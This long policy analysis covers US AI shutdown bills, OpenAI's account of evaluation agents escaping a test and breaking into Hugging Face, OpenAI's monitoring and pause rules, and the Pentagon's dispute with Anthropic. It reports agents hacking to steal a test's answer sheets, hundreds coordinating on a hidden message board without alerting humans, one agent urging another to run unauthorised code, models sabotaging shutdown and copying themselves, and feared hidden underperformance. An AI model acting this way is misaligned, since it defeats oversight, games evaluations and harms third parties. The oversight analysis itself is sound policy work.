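The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the federal government order a company to shut down a dangerous model. California's November report recommends a similar power for the state. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It has no military exclusion. Six weeks before the bill was introduced, the Commerce Department had caused a shutdown without such a law by using export controls against two of Anthropic's models.

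### The Hugging Face incident

Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could carry out complex cyberattacks. The models attacked Hugging Face to get the test's answer sheets, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the attacking agent used an existing GPT model and one that OpenAI had not yet released.

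### Which companies would have to comply

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices, or a product that incorporates such a system.
- It makes the technology available to third parties through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
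- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The bill can apply to a company that did not train the model. A cloud company that earned $500 million by hosting another developer's model would need its own way to stop that model. A developer that only publishes weights for download probably falls outside the bill, because a download is not a hosted service.

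The revenue condition leaves a gap if "such technology" means one particular model. A model released in June would have earned nothing the year before, so the bill would not apply to it until the following January at the earliest, and developers know least about a model in its first months. The phrase could also mean large AI systems in general, in which case income from a company's older models would count. That reading makes more sense of the bill, and the secretary of homeland security could adopt it. The bill requires the secretary, acting through the director of the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, to update the definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

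### What a company must be able to do

Also within 90 days, the secretary would have to issue rules requiring each company to maintain the technical ability to stop inference (running a model to produce output), cut off users' access, suspend particular users, and shut the technology down. The bill does not explain how a shutdown differs from stopping inference, though a shutdown might also include the software around the model, such as an agent's scheduled tasks.

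The power to suspend particular users is the most precise of these tools. It applies to any account, user or pattern of use that the company or the secretary identifies as risking a serious incident or a breach of the law or the company's terms of service.

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to halt training as well, but H.R. 9917 does not. Under H.R. 9917, a company has no duty to be able to stop a model it has not offered to anyone.

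When writing the rules, the secretary must consider requiring a graduated response. A company might first slow the model down, limit its computing power or disable one of its abilities, and suspend it or shut it down only if the danger is severe. The possible responses also include moving an operation that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. This fallback is closer to a safe state than anything in SB 1047. If a model that helps balance a power grid develops a fault, last month's version may keep the electricity flowing while engineers investigate. But the secretary only has to consider this requirement, and the earlier version may have the same fault.

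### When the government could order a shutdown

The secretary could issue an order after determining that one of four kinds of incident has occurred:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the technology down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the technology's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
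- a loss of control, in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

These thresholds are very uneven. The second is met only after ten deaths or $100 million in damage, while the third is met if a model hides a single action from a monitor, even if nobody is harmed. The bill does not say how strong the evidence must be, and the company has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The secretary may therefore have to act on little information or wait for the company's account.

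The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company must carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and activity data, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. The department must then verify compliance through an audit, inspection or other technical evidence, and send Congress a report on the incident and the order.

A company that disagrees has 48 hours to petition the secretary, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The secretary has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order if it files within 60 days. The bill doesn't require the company to petition the secretary first, so it could go to court on the first day.

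The bill would fine companies up to $2 million a day for breaking its general rules and up to $20 million a day for violating its emergency provisions. The smallest company it covers earns about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so the fine for defying an order could be more than fourteen times that amount. The fine would be a much smaller burden for the largest developers, but the secretary can also refer the case to the Attorney General, who may ask a court to intervene.

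The bill's definitions of all four kinds of incident exclude events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside such a test. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the exclusion arguably ended when the models got out, but OpenAI could have answered that they were still working on the test. The unreleased model may also fall outside the bill, which covers technology that a company offers to others. It is therefore doubtful whether the secretary could have issued an order over the incident that prompted the bill.

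### The bill's silence on the military

The bill does not mention the armed forces, but national security could be a reason to cover more companies. When updating the definitions, the secretary must consider the need to include companies whose work could advance AI capabilities in national security. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, exempts systems that have a national-security purpose.

If a large developer hosts a model for the US Air Force on the developer's own servers, the bill would require it to be able to stop that service, because the Air Force is a third party and the bill does not distinguish between kinds of customer. The bill also lacks the two clauses in California's SB 53 that protect federal activity. The developer could not avoid an order by arguing that the Air Force was acting lawfully or that the contract guaranteed uninterrupted service. The bill would treat foreign armed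 forces like any other customer.

A company that sells only to the military has a weak argument that the bill exempts it. The exemption covers those that offer the technology for "personal, academic, or non-commercial utilization only", and an air force does not use a model commercially. But the words "personal" and "academic" suggest students and hobbyists rather than a supplier earning at least $500 million. The argument would not help a company that also sells the same model to banks.

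If the military runs a copy on its own computers, the secretary cannot order the Department of Defense to stop, because the department is not a company earning revenue from the model or offering it to outsiders. It is less clear whether the supplier must still be able to stop that copy. The bill requires shutdown capabilities for a covered technology "of such covered entity". If this means technology the company operates, the military's copy is outside the rule. If it means technology the company developed or owns, the supplier would need a control that reaches into a classified network, which the armed forces would be very unlikely to accept. SB 1047 avoided this problem by limiting the duty to models the developer controlled. H.R. 9917 has no such limit, but its conditions depend on operating the technology and offering it as a service, so the narrower reading is more likely.

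A contractor that uses its own data centre to run another developer's model for the military falls between these two cases. The contractor operates the model and provides it as a service. If it earns enough from the technology, the contractor must be able to stop the model, whether or not the developer can access that copy.

Military use could also produce the incidents that allow an order. If an officer orders a strike on a model's advice and it hits the intended target, the deaths are intended. But if a model steering a group of drones attacks the wrong convoy and kills ten people, the secretary of homeland security could order the supplier to halt the model, possibly in the middle of an operation. The wording may also cover some intended strikes, because the conduct need only be unintended by "a developer or operator". If a developer forbids the use of its model in autonomous weapons and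 a military customer uses it that way anyway, a literal reading could allow an order over the resulting deaths even though the commander intended them. A court would probably hesitate to accept that reading, but Congress could easily rule it out by specifying whose intention counts.

Before issuing an order, the secretary must consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, but not the secretary of defense. The director might pass on military concerns, since several intelligence agencies belong to the Department of Defense, but nobody has to ask a commander whether a unit is depending on the model. The secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but the bill does not repeat this duty for emergency orders, and it never mentions the risk to military operations.

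In practice, the president could stop an order that endangered troops, since both secretaries answer to the president, but only if someone in the White House learned of the problem in time. A small amendment could add the secretary of defense to the list of officials to consult. The secretary of homeland security would then at least know what the order would interrupt, though the Pentagon would not have a veto.

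### The Senate bill and Kean's bill

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, S. 5417. As Kennedy described it, anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States would have to give it a kill switch, and the companies, rather than the federal government, would be responsible for using it. On that description, the bill would not give the government power to order a shutdown.

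On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked it. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that Paul warned an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into the analysis of drug prescriptions. He proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks instead, but Kennedy rejected the idea, saying it would cause further delay.

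Paul's objection is much weaker against H.R. 9917, because the bill's thresholds exclude nearly every maker of medical software. A hospital could still lose a tool built on a large model if the supplier shut the model down, but the hospital would not have to build the switch.

On 24 September, Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill with the same title as Kennedy's. According to his announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, the bill would require AI developers to install an emergency kill switch.

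Neither Kennedy's public description nor Kean's mentions military use. A rule like the one Kennedy describes would naturally cover sales to the Pentagon, since they take place in the United States, unless the text made an exception. It would not cover a model that the government trained for itself, because that model would not be for sale. Leaving the shutdown decision to the company removes the danger that a civilian department halts a military service without asking the Pentagon. The company alone would also decide whether to cut off a military customer, with no counterpart to H.R. 9917's consultation and appeal procedures.

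None of the three bills had become law by 5 December 2026. In mid-September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected no movement on Kennedy's proposal or on rival bills from Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance of action before the November elections was essentially gone.

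H.R. 9917 is still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new Congress meets in January. Otherwise, its sponsors would have to introduce it again. He is gaining influence in the House, because Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November and will control the chamber from January.

The bill would leave California free to create its own shutdown power, so two governments could each order the same company to stop the same model. As introduced, a competing federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep state laws that offer more protection. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu has said he would reject federal standards that prevent states from going further.

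### Objections to an ordered shutdown

Klaassen and Frazier complain that lawmakers have left it unclear who decides, what stops and when. That is only partly fair to H.R. 9917, which names the official, lists the measures and defines the incidents. But the official is a political appointee, no independent body has to confirm the finding, and a company that hid nothing may lose a week of business before the secretary answers its petition. The court can review an order, but in an emergency the judges would examine technical evidence that the government and the company had only begun to collect.

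Governments abroad have a related worry because they would have no say in the decision. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked American diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch" on US technology after sudden White House restrictions on new models. A government whose ministries or armed forces depend on an American model has good reason to ask what would happen to its service. The bill does not require the secretary making the decision to consult or warn that government beforehand. Like other users, it would receive notice from the company to the extent practicable.

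An order could also harm people who have done nothing wrong. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this problem for businesses that would have to keep operating after losing a model. The title of a Washington Examiner opinion article, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), expresses a stronger fear. A control that can halt a widely used model is an attractive target for an attacker. The graduated measures reduce the damage from a lawful order, but they don't prevent an attacker from using a stolen password, and the bill does not specifically require the shutdown controls to be secured.

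Others doubt that the switch would work when needed. Models have sabotaged shutdown mechanisms, and Semafor notes that they have also tried to copy themselves and hide their motives. DW, the German broadcaster, objects that even a successful law would rely on the cooperation of profit-seeking companies. The provisions on audits, inspections and fines are a reasonable way to deal with a reluctant company, but they would not help against a model that had escaped the company's control.

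The sponsors reply that the present situation is worse. Lieu argues that an emergency is the wrong time to invent procedures, and that in June the government had to improvise with a trade law that had no risk thresholds or graduated options. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, compares shutdown controls to a car's brakes, which let people drive faster. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is evidence that voters want companies to be able to stop their models, but not that they trust the Department of Homeland Security to decide when.

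Lieu's argument is strongest on procedure. H.R. 9917 would give a company a deadline for an answer, a route to court and a written record in Congress. The argument would be more convincing if the bill also set a standard of evidence and required the secretary to weigh the consequences of each order, because an official under pressure is most likely to go wrong on those points.

### What happened in June 2026

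On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had then identified security weaknesses and demonstrated how to exploit them.

The department's order applied only to foreign customers. American customers also lost the models because Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, Roll Call reports.

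Customers lost access to the two models, but Anthropic kept the models and could offer them again once the department allowed it. The suspension took effect within four days of the order, and probably much sooner, because Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) was already describing a worldwide shutdown on 16 June. According to James, in *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, the department lifted the controls on 30 June and customers regained access on 1 July, nineteen days after the order.

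It is uncertain whether any US government users kept access. Roll Call reports that all users lost access and James that all customers did, and neither mentions an exception for government agencies. The order did not require Anthropic to cut off American officials. If an agency had a separate installation and already knew the nationality of everyone using it, Anthropic could in principle have left that installation running, but neither account establishes that it did. Allied soldiers and officials were foreign nationals, so the order applied to them directly.

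In June the government chose a measure between doing nothing and a shutdown with worldwide effects, which Lieu describes as the only two options, but the company could not carry it out. Graduated legal powers alone would not have solved this problem. H.R. 9917 would require companies to be able to suspend particular users, which is a useful start, but not to know a user's nationality.

The secretary probably could not have issued an order under the bill in response to the June episode, although the bill's sponsors say it addresses that episode. The Amazon researchers found a way for people to misuse a model, while the bill mainly covers models that act against their developers' or operators' intentions. One could argue that Fable 5 had disobeyed Anthropic's instructions in a high-stakes context, which the bill counts as a loss of control. But the researchers' findings would not count if they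 were carrying out a structured test.

According to Small Wars Journal, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein objected that the United States had enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent standard for using it. H.R. 9917 would set a standard for orders from the Department of Homeland Security. It would not change export-control law, so the Commerce Department could still act as it did in June and would not be bound by the bill's definition of an incident or its 48-hour petition.

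## Developers' shutdown commitments and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Leading AI developers have made their own safety promises since 2023. These mostly cover models still in training or not yet released, with much less on shutting down models that customers already use. A military customer can count the ability to shut a model down against its supplier. In 2026 the US Defense Department excluded Anthropic's model Claude from its systems, partly because it feared that the company might make Claude fail in military use. Anthropic replied that it could not access the copies the military was running, and a federal court in California found that this was undisputed.

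### Promises to withhold, pause or shut down

A developer can promise to withhold a model by not training or releasing it if the risk is too high. It can also promise to pause work already under way, such as a training run, or to be able to shut down a model that is running for customers (a supplier shutdown). Withholding a model costs the company revenue but needs no special equipment, and a pause leaves expensive chips idle while competitors carry on. A supplier shutdown is technically harder because it has to reach every running copy.

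The main joint promise is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. Each promised to define the risks it would consider intolerable, to publish a framework for staying below them and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all. The commitments do not require a company to have a tested way of shutting down a model in use, and they do not mention military customers.

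The frameworks that followed usually include some promise to halt. METR lists commitments to stop development if a dangerous capability appears before suitable protections are ready. But the wording is often weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, found that companies hedged their promises to pause with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", and left unclear who could veto a decision. In California, SB 53 lets the Attorney General penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework, but there is little to enforce if the developer promised only to consider a pause.

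In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover models that might interfere with people's attempts to direct, modify or shut them down. The change is useful because it treats resistance to shutdown as a risk to measure, but it does not commit the company to being able to halt a deployed model within a given time.

### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic once made one of the firmest promises to pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 required the company to stop training more powerful models if it could not keep its safety measures ahead of their capabilities. Version 3, published in February 2026, no longer commits Anthropic to this regardless of what its competitors do. It separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still provides for a delay if Anthropic is ahead of its competitors and considers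 the risk of a catastrophe significant.

Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe. It argued that if other developers continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models.

Anthropic's argument is a serious one about training, because a company that stops for a year may never catch up. It applies much less to a model already in use. A developer that withdraws a faulty model for three days loses some revenue and annoys its customers, but it does not hand the lead to a reckless competitor. The argument therefore does not excuse companies that lack a working supplier shutdown.

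Outside reviewers criticized such revisions in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades the leading companies. They complained of a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks across the board. No company scored above C- for existential safety, which covers the most extreme risks.

OpenAI also announced, on 18 August 2026, that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets its risk thresholds, because its models were reaching or approaching the most severe ones. Most of the document dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). There are good technical reasons to update a three-year-old text, but a threshold has little value as a promise if the company reconsiders it when a model reaches it.

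### How OpenAI stops a dangerous run

OpenAI has published more than most developers about how it would stop a model, because it had to after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that several experts think the models may have reached a risk level at which OpenAI's own policy was supposed to require a temporary pause in development.

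OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, on the latest models the company intended to release. In August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It is hard to tell from outside whether the framework required either pause. Representative Greg Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, complained in a letter to OpenAI that it had not disclosed which risk level it had assigned to the models, or when.

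Under a rule introduced in the same statement, OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity that triggered an alarm unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. These check the model's tool use for data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the three teams.

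The best feature of this rule is that staff do not have to prove the model is dangerous before stopping it, so an ambiguous alarm leads to a pause.

Half an hour is still a long time for software. OpenAI aims to raise the alarm within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects the activity, so nearly an hour could pass before anyone paused anything. During the July intrusion, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this exchange and sets "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" as the eventual goal for severe cases.

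The rule is also narrower than a supplier shutdown. It requires staff to pause "the relevant activity", such as one training run or evaluation, and OpenAI does not describe how it would withdraw a model from all its customers. The monitoring behind the rule covers training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For models of the Astra class, which may have critical hacking abilities, it covers every use of tools. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing the monitored models use.

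The events of the summer suggest that OpenAI had more trouble recognising the danger than stopping it. An agent first reached the internet without permission on 26 May. An OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents around then, but the people who handled a security incident on 5 July did not grasp the importance of these findings. They removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the damaged software, and the evaluations resumed. The agents had internet access again by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face over the following days. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI to begin stopping the evaluation runs that day, 54 days after the first unauthorised access.

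Casar adds that OpenAI's security systems had also flagged suspicious activity on 27 June. He says roughly 1,200 agents coordinated through an improvised message board, about 700 of them took part in the attack, and none alerted a human. Giving every engineer a stop control would not have helped until somebody understood what the agents were doing.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since none of these monitors were running on the evaluations in question. But the company had improved its monitoring with hindsight, so the test may make the monitoring look better than it is. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute object more generally that "detection is not prevention". The thirty-minute rule partly answers this objection because it ties detection to an action.

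By the time OpenAI paused the runs, the agents had already run code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and taken passwords, which the pause could not undo. OpenAI also quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, and it is now training models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task proves impossible. That training may reduce the number of emergencies, but it depends on the model behaving as trained.

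### The letter to Congress

OpenAI also described its plans to two Democrats in the House of Representatives, Casar and Doris Matsui. Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reports that engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", which the company did not yet have as of late summer. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) notes that the company had already announced this work and that people still handle shutdowns for now.

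The Next Web dates the letter to 2 September, but Casar replied that day to a response he dates to 31 August. The thirty-minute rule comes from OpenAI's public statements earlier in August, and Reuters does not mention it in its account of the letter.

Casar called the response insufficient. He wanted the incident logs, which OpenAI had not released, and he objected that the outside investigators had received only six days of supervised access. They could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, so they could not study the first message boards in May or the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. He also noted that OpenAI had not committed to guardrails that would guarantee that the incident would not happen again.

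Anthropic also left questions unanswered. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), the company did not say how often its internally used models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year, or which internal systems a compromised model could reach. Anyone planning a shutdown needs to know which systems the model could reach to decide which connections to cut.

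OpenAI's two August statements do not mention military customers. Nor do they explain whether a severe alarm would interrupt a service that an armed force relies on, or whether anyone would warn the force first. Developers set their terms with armed forces mainly in contracts and usage policies, which are often not public. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon brought one set of these terms into open court.

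### The contract terms in dispute

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security work that runs on Anthropic's partner companies' platforms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) details the relationship. Anthropic's rules for the department were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

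For a long time the department did not treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a clause allowing it and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

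In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every departmental contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to accept. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to force it to provide Claude without restrictions.

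Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. A formal determination followed on 3 March. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

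The disputed terms prohibited two uses of Claude, as a software licence might prohibit resale. None of them gave Anthropic a way to shut Claude down. A supplier that discovers a breach of such a term can complain, go to court or, if the contract allows, stop work. The department may well have had stopping work in mind when it spoke of a veto.

### Whether Anthropic could disable Claude

Beyond the contract itself, the government said it feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour partway through an operation the company disapproved of. The four-page memorandum behind the designation relied on the idea that Anthropic would have "backdoor" access to Claude after the department had installed it in a national-security system.

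Anthropic denied having this access, and its evidence on the point went unchallenged. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful use in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which gives each request a risk score but cannot intervene or affect the model's behaviour. Anthropic cannot see the scores, nor can it directly see how the department uses the model. It has no technical means of enforcing its prohibitions on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

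The government eventually conceded that Claude itself was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings the user cannot fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that Anthropic's increasingly hostile statements in the press meant the government could not trust the company to protect the integrity of its models.

The hosted models that Anthropic withdrew in June 2026 were different, since the company evidently could cut off customers who reached them through its own service. That proves little about its control over other versions of its models.

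A model can also fail to do what a user needs without anyone interfering with it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a federal health agency, used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The government's lawyers cited this incident repeatedly, but nothing in the record suggested malice or even negligence. The incident does illustrate a difficulty for armed forces, because training can make a model refuse a task that a soldier needs done, even if the supplier has no remote switch.

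The evidence about Claude Gov also does not settle what Anthropic could do to the next version. Anthropic may be unable to alter a model the department has already installed, but it trains the replacement. If Anthropic built in a hidden tendency to perform badly at certain tasks, the department might not detect it in testing. This possibility became central to the case in the appeals court in Washington.

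### Two designations and two courts

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. In its brief to the appeals court, Anthropic (2026) distinguishes the designation at issue there, made under section 4713 of Title 41 of the US Code, from the one it was challenging in California, made under section 3252 of Title 10. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains that only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., can review designations under section 4713.

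Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may do so or otherwise manipulate a product's design or operation. A domestic company with a policy disagreement fits the second definition far more easily, which probably explains some of the difference in results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the section 3252 designation on 26 March. At that stage, the Justice Department described the designation as much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* records the Justice Department's assurance that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national-security system. That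 assurance fits a concern about Claude as a working component of military systems. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic would plant sabotage wherever it could, since code written by Claude might also contain sabotage.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair process, and acted without a sound basis under the statute. The government's conduct badly weakened its case. Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before declaring it a threat. After the announcement, the department kept negotiating and told the company they were "very close". It was still discussing cooperation on Mythos, Anthropic's newer model. Lin stressed that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

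On 8 April, however, the appeals court refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continued. According to MeriTalk, the court reasoned that one company's financial losses mattered less than the danger of judges managing how the department obtains AI during an active military conflict.

On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from performing functions that the department considered necessary and authorised by contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

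That sentence refers to Claude's design. It does not depend on Anthropic having a remote switch, so the California finding that the company lacked one does not contradict it. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk of the kind the law covers. The majority did not find that Anthropic had sabotaged a model or was planning to. A court will seldom overrule an official on a national security question in wartime if it asks only whether the official's fear was reasonable.

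Each side has won a partial victory. The court in California found the broad ban and the section 3252 designation unlawful, but the appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work. Anthropic said after the September decision that it was considering all options, including further review.

### A safeguard in civil proposals, a risk in procurement

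The civil proposals treat a supplier's ability to halt a running model as a protection for the public. SB 1047 would have required it, H.R. 9917 would require it of large providers, and California's November report calls for developers to demonstrate it to outsiders. The Pentagon's memorandum treated the same ability as a reason to exclude a supplier. A control that can halt a malfunctioning model can also halt one that is working properly, so the disagreement is about whom to trust to decide when to use it.

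Civil lawmakers worry most that a model will become dangerous and that its users may not notice. They regard the supplier as the party best able to act, with the government able to step in if it refuses. Military buyers must also consider an enemy, and their own chain of command is responsible for deciding when an operation stops. To them, a company that can halt a model is another outsider that could interrupt the operation, whether through a policy dispute, a mistake or a stolen password.

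The Pentagon has a good case on this point. Losing a model mid-operation could get people killed, and a court's award of damages a year later would not help. The department also cannot fully inspect a closed model for hidden weaknesses. A careful buyer will ask what a supplier with strong public views on military use of its product might do if it believed the military had broken the terms.

But the department's evidence was weak. The government conceded that hidden manipulation is possible with every closed model, and Anthropic differed mainly in having disagreed publicly. It had stated its two limits openly in a contract and had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. A company planning sabotage would have had more reason to sign the "all lawful uses" clause and keep quiet. Punishing a company for stating its limits also gives other developers a reason to leave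 military use out of their public commitments, which already rarely mention it.

Anthropic believes Claude Gov is unreliable for autonomous weapons, but it can neither monitor nor enforce its prohibition on that use. If the company is right about the model, the prohibition is weak protection for the people such a weapon might hit. To protect them better, Anthropic would have to keep some technical control over the model, which is what the Pentagon feared the company had.

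Several arrangements could narrow the conflict. A supplier could promise to give notice before withdrawing a military service, and the department could test each new version before installing it and keep the old one available. A contract could also require the supplier to report a dangerous fault immediately but leave the decision to halt with the department. These arrangements would suit ordinary faults better than a model that was actively evading control, because waiting out a notice period could then be disastrous.

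If an installed copy of Claude Gov began giving dangerously wrong advice, the record in California leaves little doubt that the department would have to notice the fault and stop the system under its own rules. Anthropic might not know about the fault and could not intervene.

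## Stopping rules that armed forces already have

The United States, NATO and more than fifty governments have accepted some form of the rule that people must be able to deactivate a military AI system that behaves in unintended ways, but no outsider can enforce it. The most precise stopping rule that binds armed forces by treaty dates from 1996 and covers landmines.

### The "governable" principle

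The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. The last, "governable", requires the department to build AI with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The AI must also be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences. The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, reprints the principles and applies them to AI in weapons.

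The principle covers all of the department's AI, from a drone's targeting software to a language model that drafts reports. It does not set a time limit, mention a safe state or specify who decides to deactivate a system. It binds the department's staff because the secretary of defense adopted it in a memorandum, and a later secretary could replace it the same way.

NATO adopted a similar principle, "governability", in its 2021 AI strategy and kept it in the 2024 revision. Allies promise that people will be able to take steps, such as disengaging or deactivating an AI system, when it behaves in unintended ways. This is a political commitment, and each ally applies it to its own equipment.

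*EPMwDC Case, Comparative, and Content analysis*, a study from the Lithuanian university MRU, applies the principle to a hypothetical start-up that supplies both banks and the defence ministry with software for detecting cameras pointed at computer screens. The company would check the military version against NATO's six principles instead of the AI Act.

The widest version is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The declaration is not legally binding. Under it, states "should" adopt safeguards against failures, and deactivating a system is only an example of how to respond. A state could endorse the declaration, field a weapon that nobody can recall, and argue that other safeguards were appropriate.

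### What Directive 3000.09 requires of a weapon

The directive is more specific than the principles. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human input after someone activates it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or particular groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Both kinds of weapon must meet two requirements about stopping them.

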